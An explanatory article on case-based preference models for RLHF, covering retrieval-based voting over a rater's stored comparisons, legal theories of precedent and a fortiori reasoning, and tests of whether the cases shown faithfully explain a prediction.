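# Explanation by precedent and rater correction in case-based preference models

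## How a model can predict a rater's preference from stored choices

A preference model predicts which of two answers a person would choose. Developers of large language models use preference models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a preference model generalises from their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the preference model scores highly. The usual pipeline pools the choices of many people. Some newer work models each person separately, and there the *rater* is the person whose preferences the model predicts.

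Every preference model makes mistakes, such as predicting that a rater would prefer the long answer when the rater would have chosen the short one. What the rater can then inspect and change depends on how the model uses past choices. In one design, training adjusts a large set of numerical parameters to fit those choices. The rater sees a score for each answer and can supply more choices for another round of training. A *case-based preference model* instead keeps the past choices and looks up the most similar ones when it judges a new pair of answers. The rater can read those choices, delete one, change which answer it records as the winner, or add a new one.

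### Comparisons and the learned reward model

Both designs start from *comparisons*, each consisting of a prompt, two candidate answers and a *label* that records which answer the rater chose. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) write the prompt as *x* and the answers as *y* and *y′*, with a label of 1 if the rater preferred *y* and 0 if the rater preferred *y′*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that people often find choosing between two answers easier than scoring each one, and do it more reliably. But the label carries less information than scores would, because it doesn't record how strongly the rater preferred the chosen answer. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) allows a third label, neutral, for pairs between which the rater has no preference, but many datasets record only two outcomes.

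To get from comparisons to a prediction, most work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score *r(x, y)*, its reward, and that the probability of choosing one answer over another depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being the rater's choice. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it, and an answer's score is meaningful only in comparison with another's.

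The scores have to come from somewhere, and training supplies them. Write *y⁺* for the chosen answer and *y⁻* for the rejected one. Over *N* comparisons, training minimises the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{+}) - r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big)$$

A comparison adds 0.31 to the sum if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Training adjusts the parameters so that the rejected answer scores higher less often. This method is logistic regression on score differences, and a network fitted this way is called a *learned reward model*.

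Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the standard way to build a preference model in *Using Context Is Not Enough*. A language model turns the prompt and one answer into a vector, and a final layer multiplies that vector by a list of weights to give the score. Every comparison in the training set is used to adjust the same weights and the same underlying network, but none is looked up when the trained model makes a prediction. Each score reflects thousands of choices at once, and the model has no record of which few mattered most for it.

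Fitting the model to a single person does not change this. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, trained a separate reward model for each user on that user's comparisons alone, and *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) builds a set of reward models with the same per-user loss. Barreto and colleagues' model learns a set of features *φ(x, y)* from many raters together and then freezes them. A new rater needs only a list of weights *w*, one for each feature, and the reward is the weighted sum ⟨*φ(x, y)*, *w*⟩. With 32 features and ten comparisons from each new rater, it predicted about 70% of choices correctly. The raters were simulated, and each liked or disliked 13 computable properties of a text, such as its length. Thirty-two weights are far easier to inspect than a billion parameters, but a rater who disagrees with a prediction still cannot find in them the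 earlier choice that led to it.

### Keeping the choices

Predicting from stored examples is a much older idea than language models. It comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that Janet Kolodner and, separately, Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza set out in the early 1990s. Case-based reasoning relies on the rule of thumb that "similar problems tend to have similar solutions". A case-based reasoner keeps a *case base* of solved problems. Given a new problem, it finds the most similar old ones and adapts their solutions.

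That scheme fits preferences badly because it assumes that each problem has a correct solution worth storing. Hüllermeier and Cheng, in *Preference-based CBR*, give the example of summarising an article, where many summaries are acceptable and a reader likes some better than others. Their cases therefore record "*y* is better than *z* for problem *x*" instead of "*y* solves *x*". Such a case can be useful even if nobody knows the best solution, and it keeps the losing candidate on record.

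For a new problem their method retrieves the *K* nearest old problems and pools all the preferences attached to them. It then asks which ideal solution *y\** would make those preferences most likely, on the assumption that people favour whatever lies closer to the ideal. If Δ is the distance between two solutions, the probability of preferring *y* to *z* is

$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(z,y^{*}) - \Delta(y,y^{*})]\big)$$

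where β measures how reliable the choices are, with β = 0 for someone who picks at random. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with −βΔ(*y*, *y\**) in the place of the reward. The difference lies in the data behind it: a learned reward model fits one function to every comparison, while this method fits a small model to the neighbours of the problem at hand and starts afresh for the next one.

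### Encode, store, retrieve, combine

A case-based preference model for text doesn't need the ideal solution and can work in four steps. First, an *encoder*, a network that turns text into vectors, encodes each past comparison. The system then stores the vector with the original text and the label as a *case*. When a new pair arrives, the system encodes it the same way and retrieves the *k* most similar cases, usually measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Finally, it combines their labels into a verdict.

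*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a current system that goes through all four steps, though for another task. CaseLaw, from the social media company Xiaohongshu, decides how risky a post is under the platform's rules. A model trained on 100,000 annotated posts first reduces each new post to a structured description containing verbatim passages, the core claim, the topic and the type of expression. A fixed encoder turns the description into a vector, and the system retrieves the 16 nearest cases from a library of 40,000. Each case has its own similarity threshold, and a retrieved case that reaches it counts as one vote for its label, no matter how far it exceeds the threshold. The label with the most votes wins, and mean similarity breaks ties. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a human reviewer.

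The system uses no language model after retrieval. The library also holds a written rationale for every case, which auditors can read but which does not affect the vote. When the platform changes its policy, its staff edit the labels and thresholds in the library and leave the networks unchanged. Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts, of which 10,000 changed label under a revised policy, and reached up to 86.8% precision and 90.1% recall in individual risk categories. The same method can be applied to one person's preferences without much change, but those figures are for a shared policy applied to single posts, so they are weak evidence of how well it would predict one person's taste in answers.

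An alternative to equal votes is to weight each case by its similarity. Let *s_i* be the similarity of case *i* to the new pair, *c_i* the answer that its label supports, and *N_k* the set of *k* retrieved cases. The support for answer *a* is

$$V(a) = \sum_{i \in N_k} s_i \cdot \mathbf{1}\{c_i = a\}$$

where the indicator **1** equals 1 if the case supports *a* and 0 otherwise. The model predicts the answer with more support, and dividing *V(a)* by the total for both answers gives its share of the vote. Sums of this form turn up elsewhere in work on reward models. *CTTS* (2025) uses one to decide which reward model to trust on a question, by weighting each model's record on the most similar stored questions.

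Suppose a new prompt comes with a short answer and a long one, and the case base holds six comparisons in which the same rater chose between a shorter and a longer answer.

| Case | Similarity to the new pair | Rater chose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | short |
| 2 | 0.80 | long |
| 3 | 0.70 | long |
| 4 | 0.60 | short |
| 5 | 0.50 | long |
| 6 | 0.45 | long |

With *k* = 5, the model leaves out the sixth case. The weights add up to 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.50 = 2.00 for the long answer and 0.90 + 0.60 = 1.50 for the short answer. The model therefore predicts the long answer, with 57% of the weight, even though the most similar case favors the short one. A rater who prefers the short answer can see all five cases and check the addition.

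The 57% is a share of similarity, not a probability. In a Bradley–Terry model the same figure would correspond to a reward gap of 0.29, which training would have tuned against real choices, whereas the share has not been tuned at all. The share also changes with *k*. At *k* = 1 or 2 the model predicts short, at 3 it predicts long, at 4 the two sides tie at 1.50 each, and at 6 long wins with 62%. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) varied the number of retrieved cases in moderation and toxicity decisions and found no value that suited every group. Accuracy levelled off at three cases for one group and at five for another, and was still rising at ten for a third. Very small values gave erratic results.

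### Making the order of the answers irrelevant

Case-based preference models have a complication that ordinary case-based reasoning does not, because each comparison contains two answers and one has to come first. If the encoder reads them in order, it can represent the same pair in two different ways, and the model may favour the long answer when it comes first and the short one when the order changes. A sound model must give each answer the same probability in either order, so if it gives 57% to the second answer, it must also give that answer 57% when it comes first.

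Barreto and colleagues achieve this by scoring the difference *φ(x, y)* − *φ(x, y′)* between the features of the two answers, which changes sign when the answers are swapped. In a case base, one can store each case as the chosen answer's vector minus the rejected answer's, and encode the new pair as the first answer's vector minus the second's. A positive similarity between a stored case and the new pair then counts for the first answer and a negative one for the second, weighted by its size, which the table lists. Reversing the order of the new pair changes the sign of every similarity but not its size.

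Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, reached an equivalent result from similarities between single items. For a new pair (*a*, *b*), a stored pair (*c*, *d*) and an ordinary similarity measure *K*, their preference kernel is

$$K_{\text{pref}} = K(a,c) + K(b,d) - K(a,d) - K(b,c)$$

The two pairs count as similar when their first items resemble each other and their second items do too. They count as opposite when the first item of each pair resembles the second item of the other. For example, if the first items have a similarity of 0.9, the second items 0.8, and the two crossed combinations 0.3 and 0.2, the kernel gives 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.2. Swapping *a* and *b* changes the result to −1.2. If *K* is an inner product of feature vectors, the same four terms come from subtracting the vectors within each pair and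 taking the inner product of the two differences.

If the subtraction method uses every stored case instead of only *k* of them, and measures similarity by plain inner products, the total support for the first answer is the inner product of the new difference vector with the sum of all the stored ones. That sum is a fixed list of weights, like the one in Barreto and colleagues' model, and the individual cases can no longer be distinguished in it. The cut-off at retrieval keeps a case-based model local and its verdict traceable to a handful of choices.

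Another drawback of relying on retrieved cases is that the vote can prefer *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*, because each pair may retrieve different neighbours. A model that scores each answer separately never produces such a cycle. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) describes this as a general choice between learning a utility for each option and learning a function of the pair, and notes that the second approach needs a lot of data to learn regularities such as transitivity. Because people's preferences are sometimes inconsistent, *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (2020) uses the kernel *K(a,c)K(b,d)* − *K(a,d)K(b,c)*, which changes sign when the two answers in a pair swap places but does not assume a single underlying score.

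A designer also has to decide what to compare when measuring similarity. Subtracting one answer from the other removes much of what they share, including the subject of the prompt, so the nearest cases may be about a different subject and resemble the new pair only in how the two answers differ. Dong and colleagues compared only the prompts, as Hüllermeier and Cheng compared problems. This finds earlier choices on the same subject, but the answers in those choices may have differed in ways unrelated to how the new answers differ.

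### Three ways of using the retrieved cases

The simplest way to use the retrieved cases is a weighted vote. Every case counts toward the sum, and its similarity and label determine its contribution, so anyone with the list of cases, similarities and labels can recompute the result.

Chen and Zhang add a judgment step between retrieval and decision. A person or a language model marks each of 15 retrieved cases either as a *precedent*, a case similar enough in substance to support deciding the new one the same way, or as not applicable. The labels of the selected precedents then determine the outcome. In the running example, a decider might reject cases 2 and 3 because their prompts had asked for detailed instructions. That leaves two choices for short and one for long, which changes the prediction. The precedents are binding because the decider chooses which cases count but has no further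 control over the result. Accepting every retrieved case would be equivalent to the plain vote, which Chen and Zhang plot as a reference line. Their decisions were about removing Reddit comments and rating toxic posts on behalf of groups, not individual raters.

The third way is to put the cases in a language model's prompt and ask it to predict the choice. Dong and colleagues did this with the user's three most similar past comparisons, and a 7-billion-parameter model's predictions were close to chance. In another study, He and colleagues put up to eight of an evaluator's earlier judgments in the prompt, but chose them at random from that person's record rather than by similarity. Their data were 4,200 judgments by 32 trained human annotators.

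A prompt of this kind can contain the same five cases as the vote, and a rater could edit them just as easily, but no formula connects their labels to the answer. The language model may follow the recorded choices, or it may respond to the content of the cases and be little affected by those choices. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models differ in this respect when they decide refund and warranty requests. In Wang and colleagues' tests on preference data, reversing the labels in the prompt changed only 14.05% of the predictions that had been correct.

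## What makes a past choice a precedent

If reversing the labels in a prompt leaves most predictions unchanged, the rater's earlier choices were hardly the reason for those predictions. A weighted vote avoids that problem because every label enters the sum, but a sum of similarities doesn't explain why an old choice should decide a new one. For example, the rater may have picked a short answer because the long one was full of mistakes. That choice would be a poor guide to choosing between two accurate answers of different lengths. Courts face the same difficulty whenever a lawyer cites an earlier judgment, and legal theorists have worked out in some detail when an earlier decision is a reason for a later one.

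### Precedents and other uses of a case

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares how judges decide cases with how developers align AI models. It adopts an old dictionary definition of a precedent as a previous case that may serve as "an example or rule for subsequent cases". Precedent is special in law because it can bind judges, who sometimes have to follow decisions they disagree with.

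Suppose a rater chose a 60-word answer over a 400-word one to a question about boiling eggs. A decider who uses this choice as an *example* learns something about the rater's taste but can still decide the next pair differently. If the choice is a binding *precedent*, the decider must either predict the shorter answer in the next pair or name a relevant difference. A *rule*, such as "for cooking questions, prefer the shorter answer", covers every pair that fits its wording, and the decider can apply it without looking at past cases.

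*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) surveys methods that explain a model by showing items from its training data, including prototypes and counterfactuals. A *prototype* represents a whole data set or class. The egg comparison could be a prototype of the rater's choices of short answers even when the new prompt is about tax law. A *counterfactual* is the closest item for which the model makes a different prediction. It shows what would have to change for the prediction to change, whereas a precedent supports the prediction the model made.

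Some comparisons are weak precedents however similar they are to the new pair. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose collecting judged user questions to guide AI models, and warn against relying on cases that lack key details or whose outcome people don't much care about. Choices in which a rater had almost no preference are weak precedents for the same reason, but they are indistinguishable from firm choices in the case base.

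### Following and distinguishing

A court facing a binding precedent must either follow it or distinguish it. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) illustrates this with an airline that refused to let a passenger board with a pet crocodile. A court found no discrimination because the animal posed a safety or hygiene risk, even though the passenger kept it on a leash or in a cage. The next passenger has a dog that poses the same kind of risk and is also on a leash. The leash can't justify a ruling for this passenger, since the first court gave it less weight than the risk. But the second court can rule for the passenger on the ground that the dog is an assistance animal, a fact the first court never had to weigh.

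*Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) sets out a scheme in which a difference between a precedent and a new case distinguishes the precedent only if it weakens the argument for the side that won. For example, a rater might have chosen a short answer when the long one repeated itself. If the long answer in a new pair repeats itself and also contains an error, the error is a difference, but it strengthens the argument for the short answer. A prompt that asks for step-by-step instructions does weaken that argument, so a decider could use it to distinguish the old choice.

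The other side can then try to downplay the distinction. It might cancel the request for steps by pointing out that the short answer in the new pair already lists them. If the difference is instead that the new long answer doesn't repeat itself, the other side might substitute another fault in that answer, such as going off topic, for the missing repetition.

In law, authority matters as well as resemblance. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) treats an earlier relevant decision as potentially binding only if it comes from a court with authority over the one deciding the present case. Even then, the decision can lose its force, for instance if it is overruled by a court with the power to do so. A single rater's choices have no such hierarchy, and the rater can overrule any of them. A model that predicts the rater is more like a lower court, because it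 has to work with the decisions it receives.

### A fortiori constraint

The philosopher John Horty formalised these ideas, and Mullins restates his definitions. A *factor* is a relevant fact that favours one side. Horty's simplest model, the result model, relies on a fortiori reasoning: if a side won before, it must win again whenever its position is at least as strong. Write *X* for the factors in the old case, *Y* for those in the new one and *s* for the side that won. A superscript *s* picks out the factors that favour this side, and *s̄* those that favour the other. The new case is at least as strong for *s* when

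$$X^{s} \subseteq Y^{s} \quad \text{and} \quad Y^{\bar{s}} \subseteq X^{\bar{s}}$$

A past choice is a precedent for a new pair when everything that favoured the winner is also present there and nothing new favours the loser. The table applies this test to an old comparison, in which the rater chose the short answer, and three new pairs.

| Pair | Favours the short answer | Favours the long answer | Outcome under the result model |
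|---|---|---|---|
| Old comparison | factual question; long answer repeats itself | long answer gives an example | (rater chose short) |
| A | factual question; long answer repeats itself | nothing | short |
| B | factual question; long answer repeats itself | long answer gives an example; prompt asks for detail | open |
| C | factual question | long answer gives an example | open |

Pair A lacks the only factor that favoured the long answer, so the old choice settles it in favour of the short one. Pair B adds a request for detail, which favours the long answer, so a decider can distinguish the old choice. Pair C lacks the repetition, and the old choice alone doesn't show whether the rater would still have preferred the short answer without it.

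A stated reason could settle pair C. In Horty's reason model, a case also records which factors the decider relied on, and these outweigh all the factors that favoured the losing side. If the rater had explained the old choice by saying that the question was factual, that reason would outweigh the example. The example is the only factor that favours the long answer in pair C, so the model would have to predict the short answer. A longer explanation would constrain the model less. If the rater had mentioned both the factual question and the repetition, the reason would not apply to pair C.

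Ordinary comparisons don't include a reason for the choice. This matters to the argument for aligning AI by precedent because, in Caputo's account of adjudication, a judge's reasons inform whoever later uses the decision as a precedent. Feng and colleagues collected something similar in six workshops, where they asked 20 legal experts which features of a user's question affected the kind of answer an AI model should give. For a question from a mobile game company, the experts mentioned the involvement of minors and the kind of data the company collects. Features like these could serve as factors, and an explanation could then name how a new question resembles an old one. Their proposal describes how to build a repository of such cases but doesn't test whether a model's decisions would follow the reasons in it. For one rater's preferences, someone would also have to work out which features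 matter to that person and whether each one counts for or against an answer.

A fortiori reasoning needs no numerical weights, but *Combining A Fortiori Reasoning and a Similarity Measure in Case-Based Reasoning*, a master's thesis, reports that it leaves a significant number of cases undecided. The thesis adds a similarity measure to deal with them. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues apply the same theory to machine learning. They treat training data as legal cases to analyse how a system uses its data, or how it should.

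Inconsistent choices cause more trouble because Horty defines the permissible decisions only for a consistent case base, one whose cases never rank the same two reasons in opposite orders. A rater who chose the short answer on Monday and the long one on Friday, with the same factors present, has broken that condition. A weighted vote can still give a prediction, because it counts one case for each side.

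### Justifying a preference between two answers

Most explanations by similar cases justify a class label. For example, a post is labeled toxic because a similar post was toxic. A preference is a relation between two answers, so it isn't obvious what a similar case would be. In *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier (2020) considers the natural requirement that the preferred items resemble each other and the rejected items do too, but he points out that few stored preferences may meet it.

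His alternative is an analogy, in which *a* relates to *b* as *c* relates to *d*. If the rater preferred *a* to *b*, the analogy suggests that the rater will prefer *c* to *d*, even if *c* looks nothing like *a*. For features scaled from 0 to 1, one measure of how well the analogy holds is

$$v(a,b,c,d) = 1 - \big|(a-b) - (c-d)\big|$$

provided that both differences have the same sign, and 0 otherwise. Averaging this over all the features gives a score for the whole analogy. In the learning method on which Hüllermeier builds, the *k* stored preferences with the highest scores then vote.

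Suppose the feature is length, and the rater once chose an answer of length 0.1 over one of length 0.4. The new answers have lengths 0.6 and 0.9. Each differs in length from its old counterpart by 0.5, so the pairs are not very similar. But the first answer is shorter by 0.3 in both pairs, so the analogy gets the maximum score of 1. The explanation would be that the rater preferred the shorter answer before, when the difference in length was the same. The subtraction method for storing comparisons uses the same idea.

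Equal differences in length may not matter equally to a rater. Someone who prefers 100 words to 400 may be indifferent between 600 and 900. Hüllermeier also allows ratios, which make the analogy much worse because the shorter answer is a quarter as long as the other in the old pair and two-thirds as long in the new one. A designer who picks the measure therefore makes an assumption about the rater's taste.

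The rater also has to be able to recognise the shared difference. Hüllermeier's example uses 172 mathematics journals, described by five citation measures and sorted into quality categories. The manager of a category B journal could learn that it differs from a category A journal much as two other journals differ from each other, for instance by 100 articles a year. The numbers in a text encoder's vectors have no such plain meaning. For this reason, Hüllermeier prefers selecting meaningful features to learning new ones. Poché and colleagues describe a similar problem with ordinary similarity. A person shown two red, round objects may assume that the colour matters when the model is responding to the shape.

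An analogy can also explain why a difference is too small to matter. Suppose a manager's journal differs from a B-rated journal by as much as two other B-rated journals differ from each other. Seeing this, the manager may accept a B rating. In a preference model, an earlier pair that differed in the same way and left the rater neutral could likewise show that a difference is too small to matter, if the case base records neutral judgments. Hüllermeier describes his evidence as anecdotal and calls for a user study. He also leaves open which of many analogies would make the best explanation.

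### When the nearest case explains little

In a vote, the most similar case may disagree with the prediction, as happened in the running example. Poché and colleagues warn that presenting a similar case with a different outcome as support for a prediction confuses people.

A nearest case that does agree may still be uninformative. Suppose that the longer the long answer is, the more this rater favours the short one, and that the long answer in a new pair is three times as long as the short one. The case base holds these choices:

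- a long answer 3.2 times as long, where the rater chose short
- a long answer 1.6 times as long, where the rater chose short
- a long answer 1.4 times as long, where the rater chose long

The model predicts short. The case at 1.6 supports this prediction a fortiori. If the rater chose short when the other answer was only 1.6 times as long, there is even more reason to expect the same choice when it is three times as long. The case at 3.2 is the nearest, but it doesn't support the prediction a fortiori, because the short answer had a bigger advantage there than it has now. The case at 1.4 is the *nearest unlike neighbour*, the most similar case with the opposite outcome, and it shows roughly where the rater's preference changes.

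*Explanation-oriented retrieval* picks cases for their value as explanations instead of their closeness to the new case. Doyle and colleagues developed it in 2004, and two years later Cummins and Bridge found a way to do it with less hand-built knowledge about the subject. *Even if Explanations* (2023) describes three versions of their method, all of which start by finding the nearest unlike neighbour. Sim-Miss picks the case most similar to this neighbour among those that share the new case's outcome. That case can be far from the new one, so Global-Sim also requires the explaining case to lie between the two in overall similarity. Attr-Sim applies the same test to each feature and requires most of them to pass. In *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys* (2024), the ideal explaining case is the one closest to the unlike neighbour and furthest from the new case. In the example above, all three versions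 would select the case at 1.6.

A case that far from the new pair may not have been among the *k* cases that voted. If so, it would justify the prediction without having helped produce it. Text also has no single scale from "short" to "long", so the encoder determines what lies between two comparisons.

### Binding people to the cases they select

Chen and Zhang tested whether their binding method, case law grounding, leads to better decisions than written rules, and whether requiring the decider to follow the selected cases makes a difference. In one task, people decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities, and the moderators' real decisions served as the correct answers. In the other, people rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. The correct answer there was the average rating from one of two groups, either people who had both seen and been targets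 of toxic posts online or people who had only seen them.

The study had 35 participants from Reddit and 60 from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Participants using case law grounding selected precedents from the 15 most similar past cases, and the most common decision among the selected cases became the outcome. If there was a tie or a participant selected nothing, the decision in the most similar case was used. Other participants worked from the community's published rules or from guidelines for rating toxicity. The language model GPT-4 Turbo also did both versions of the task.

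The table gives the gain in accuracy over written rules, in percentage points, with *p*-values in brackets.

| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, seen but not targeted | 16.7 (0.010) | 23.6 (0.004) |
| Toxicity, seen and targeted | 19.1 (0.019) | 20.8 (0.006) |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 (0.045) | 23.9 (0.011) |
| r/Games | 16.0 (0.029) | 32.9 (0.006) |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (0.721) | 10.6 (0.229) |

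After selecting their precedents, participants also gave a decision of their own, which didn't have to agree with the selected cases. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions from written rules. In the fifth group, r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their personal conflicts, free decisions were 20.0 points more accurate than decisions from the rules (*p* = 0.020), while binding precedents brought no significant gain.

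Chen and Zhang conclude that binding is important, and the pattern in four groups supports this. But they compared the bound and the free decisions with the rules separately, and finding a significant gain for one but not the other doesn't show that the two differ. The moderation samples were also small. Each participant judged ten items, and r/Coronavirus had only one batch, so the largest gain for people comes from ten comments. For r/AmItheAsshole, Chen and Zhang suggest that lenient moderation of ambiguous comments left less room for cases to improve on rules. That might explain the small gain from binding, but not why people did so much better when they were free to depart from their own selections.

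One rater's preferences may be harder to predict than an average toxicity rating, because averaging smooths out individual quirks and momentary lapses. The participants also belonged to the groups whose judgments they were trying to match, whereas a preference model usually has to predict someone else's choices.

### Reaching the verdict first

A decider could settle on an answer for some other reason and then select whichever cases support it. In the running example, a decider who wants the short answer can reject cases 2 and 3, and one who wants the long answer can accept all five. Both follow the binding rule, which ensures that the selected cases determine the outcome but doesn't explain why the decider selected them.

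Case law grounding allows a decider's leaning towards a verdict to influence which past cases count as precedents. Its definition of a precedent covers cases that fall on the same side of the decision boundary as the new one, which is hard to judge without some idea of the verdict. The language model's prompt also gave each past decision before the question of whether the case was relevant. The model assessed each case in a separate prompt, so it couldn't tally the precedents for each side as it went along, but an initial leaning towards removing a comment could still have affected each answer.

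Judges have the same freedom, and Caputo notes that scholars disagree about how far considerations other than precedent drive their decisions. Mullins examines one use of this freedom, in which a court avoids a precedent by pointing to a fact the earlier court didn't rely on and treating the old outcome as if it had depended on that fact. In pair C, for example, the rater's stated reason was that the question was factual, but a decider who wanted the long answer could insist that the repetition had mattered too. Mullins shows that if courts could do this without limit, the reason model would reduce to the result model, and stated reasons would no longer constrain anyone. He regards the practice as a restricted form of overruling and looks for further limits on it.

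Even then, the a fortiori constraint would still require choosing the short answer in pair A. Case law grounding has no such minimum requirement, because a participant may mark any case as not applicable.

The results count against the idea that people merely picked cases to fit a verdict. If everyone had done so, the bound and free decisions would have agreed whenever some of the retrieved cases supported the verdict. On r/AmItheAsshole, the bound and free decisions gained 3.3 and 20.0 points over the same baseline, so they must have differed on at least one decision in six. There is no equivalent evidence for the language model, because Chen and Zhang didn't collect free decisions from it, as the 15 cases would not all fit in its context window.

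They respond to worries about hidden reasoning by arguing that a recorded selection makes a judgment easier to audit. Two deciders who disagree can compare the cases they accepted, and a rater can do the same with a model's selection. In the running example, restoring case 2 produces a tie, which the closest case resolves in favour of the short answer. The outcome changes to long only if the rater also restores case 3. Over many decisions, a rater could also check whether the decider rejects cases about detailed instructions only when they favour the long answer.

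Case law grounding records which cases the decider selected but not why, because Chen and Zhang wanted to spare participants from writing arguments. A rater can dispute the rejection of case 2 but has to guess what the decider thought was different about it. If the decider named a difference for each rejected case, as a court does when it distinguishes a precedent, the rater would have a specific claim to check, though this would take more work.

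## When the cases shown are the cases that decided

A list of selected precedents shows which cases a decider accepted, but it may leave out the decider's reasons for accepting them. A weighted vote has no such decider, but the cases shown are the real reason for its prediction only under certain conditions. The encoder can violate those conditions even when the votes add up to the prediction.

### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

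Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Suppose a learned reward model scores a long answer above a short one, and a separate program then finds two old comparisons in which the rater chose the longer answer. The rater may find these comparisons convincing even though the reward model looked up neither.

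Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, because that requires knowing how the model works, and a reader who knew that wouldn't need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the explanations that highlight words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

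Tests of faithfulness therefore compare the explanation with the model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This standard is hard for a voting model to meet, because a rater who has seen five cases knows how the model reached this verdict, but can predict its verdict on a slightly different pair only by guessing which cases it would retrieve.

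### Consistency, sufficiency and completeness

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, turn faithfulness into two probabilities. Let *f(x)* be the model's prediction for an input *x*, here a prompt with two answers, and let *e(x)* be the explanation. *Consistency* is the probability that another input with the same explanation also gets the same prediction:

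$$m^{c}(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)\big)$$

where *x′* comes from the inputs that the model meets in practice. *Sufficiency* also counts inputs to which the explanation applies but for which the system gave a different one:

$$m^{s}(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x)\ \text{applies to}\ x'\big)$$

Averaging either quantity over all inputs gives a score for the whole system.

Suppose each explanation is the single nearest case, and ten new pairs share the same one. If a learned reward model predicts the short answer for eight of them and the long answer for two, consistency is 0.8 for each of the eight and 0.2 for each of the two, an average of 0.68. A model that copies the label of the nearest case gives all ten the same prediction, so its consistency is 1.

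Sufficiency is harder to define, because someone has to decide when a case applies to a pair for which the model did not cite it. Dasgupta and colleagues consider two rules. Under the first, a case applies to every pair that has it as its nearest neighbour, but a reader can't check this without the whole case base. Under the second, a case applies to every pair within a fixed distance. This is easier to check, but it can lower the score even of a model that copies the nearest case's label, because a pair within that distance may have a closer neighbour with the opposite label.

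When an explanation shows several cases, its consistency depends on how much it includes. In the running example, cases 2, 3 and 5 (long) outweighed cases 1 and 4 (short) by 2.00 to 1.50. Any other pair with the same cases, labels and similarities must get the same verdict. But the same five cases could be retrieved for another pair with similarities of 0.90 and 0.85 for the short choices and 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45 for the long ones. Short would then win by 1.75 to 1.55, so an explanation that omits the similarities is not perfectly consistent.

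This reasoning requires knowing the voting rule. An outsider who sees only predictions and explanations has to estimate consistency from pairs of predictions that share an explanation. Such pairs may never appear, since a rater's 200 stored comparisons can form about 2.5 billion different sets of five. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that when every explanation is unique, no finite sample can distinguish a system with perfect scores from one that scores 0.5 on both measures. In their test on film reviews, a method that highlighted every word of a review had an estimated score of 0 on both measures, although its true score was 1.

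*IAEval* (Gu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses stricter definitions for explanations that cite training examples. The cited examples are *sufficient* if a model trained on them alone makes the same prediction, and *complete* if the remaining examples no longer support it. The five cases of the running example are sufficient, because a vote among them gives long. They are not complete, because the sixth case, which just missed the cut at 0.45, also records a choice of long. If the rater deletes all five cited cases, the prediction depends on the sixth alone and is still long.

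### Deleting cases and reversing labels

The *deletion test* removes the cited cases to see whether the judgment changes. A correct report of the vote can fail this test if another case, such as the sixth one here, replaces a deleted case. A more informative version removes only cases that supported the verdict. If any one of the three cited cases favoring long is deleted, the sixth case moves up and long still wins. Deleting cases 2 and 3 leaves long with 0.95 and short with 1.50, so the prediction changes to short.

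Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, framed the general problem as finding the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip a prediction. They point out that there may be several such sets. In the running example, deleting cases 2 and 5 flips the prediction, and so does deleting cases 2 and 3. A deletion that flips the prediction therefore shows that the removed cases mattered together, but it doesn't show that only those cases could have made the difference.

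The *label-reversal test* swaps the chosen and rejected answers in the cited cases. No case leaves the case base, so no replacement can move up. Reversing all five labels gives short 2.00 and long 1.50. A full reversal always changes the verdict of this kind of vote unless there is a tie. Here, one reversal is enough to change it, because the case's weight moves from one side to the other. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, found that relabelling could also flip a trained linear classifier's prediction with fewer examples than removal. Reversing the labels is not guaranteed to change a prompted language model's verdict, as Wang and colleagues' test showed.

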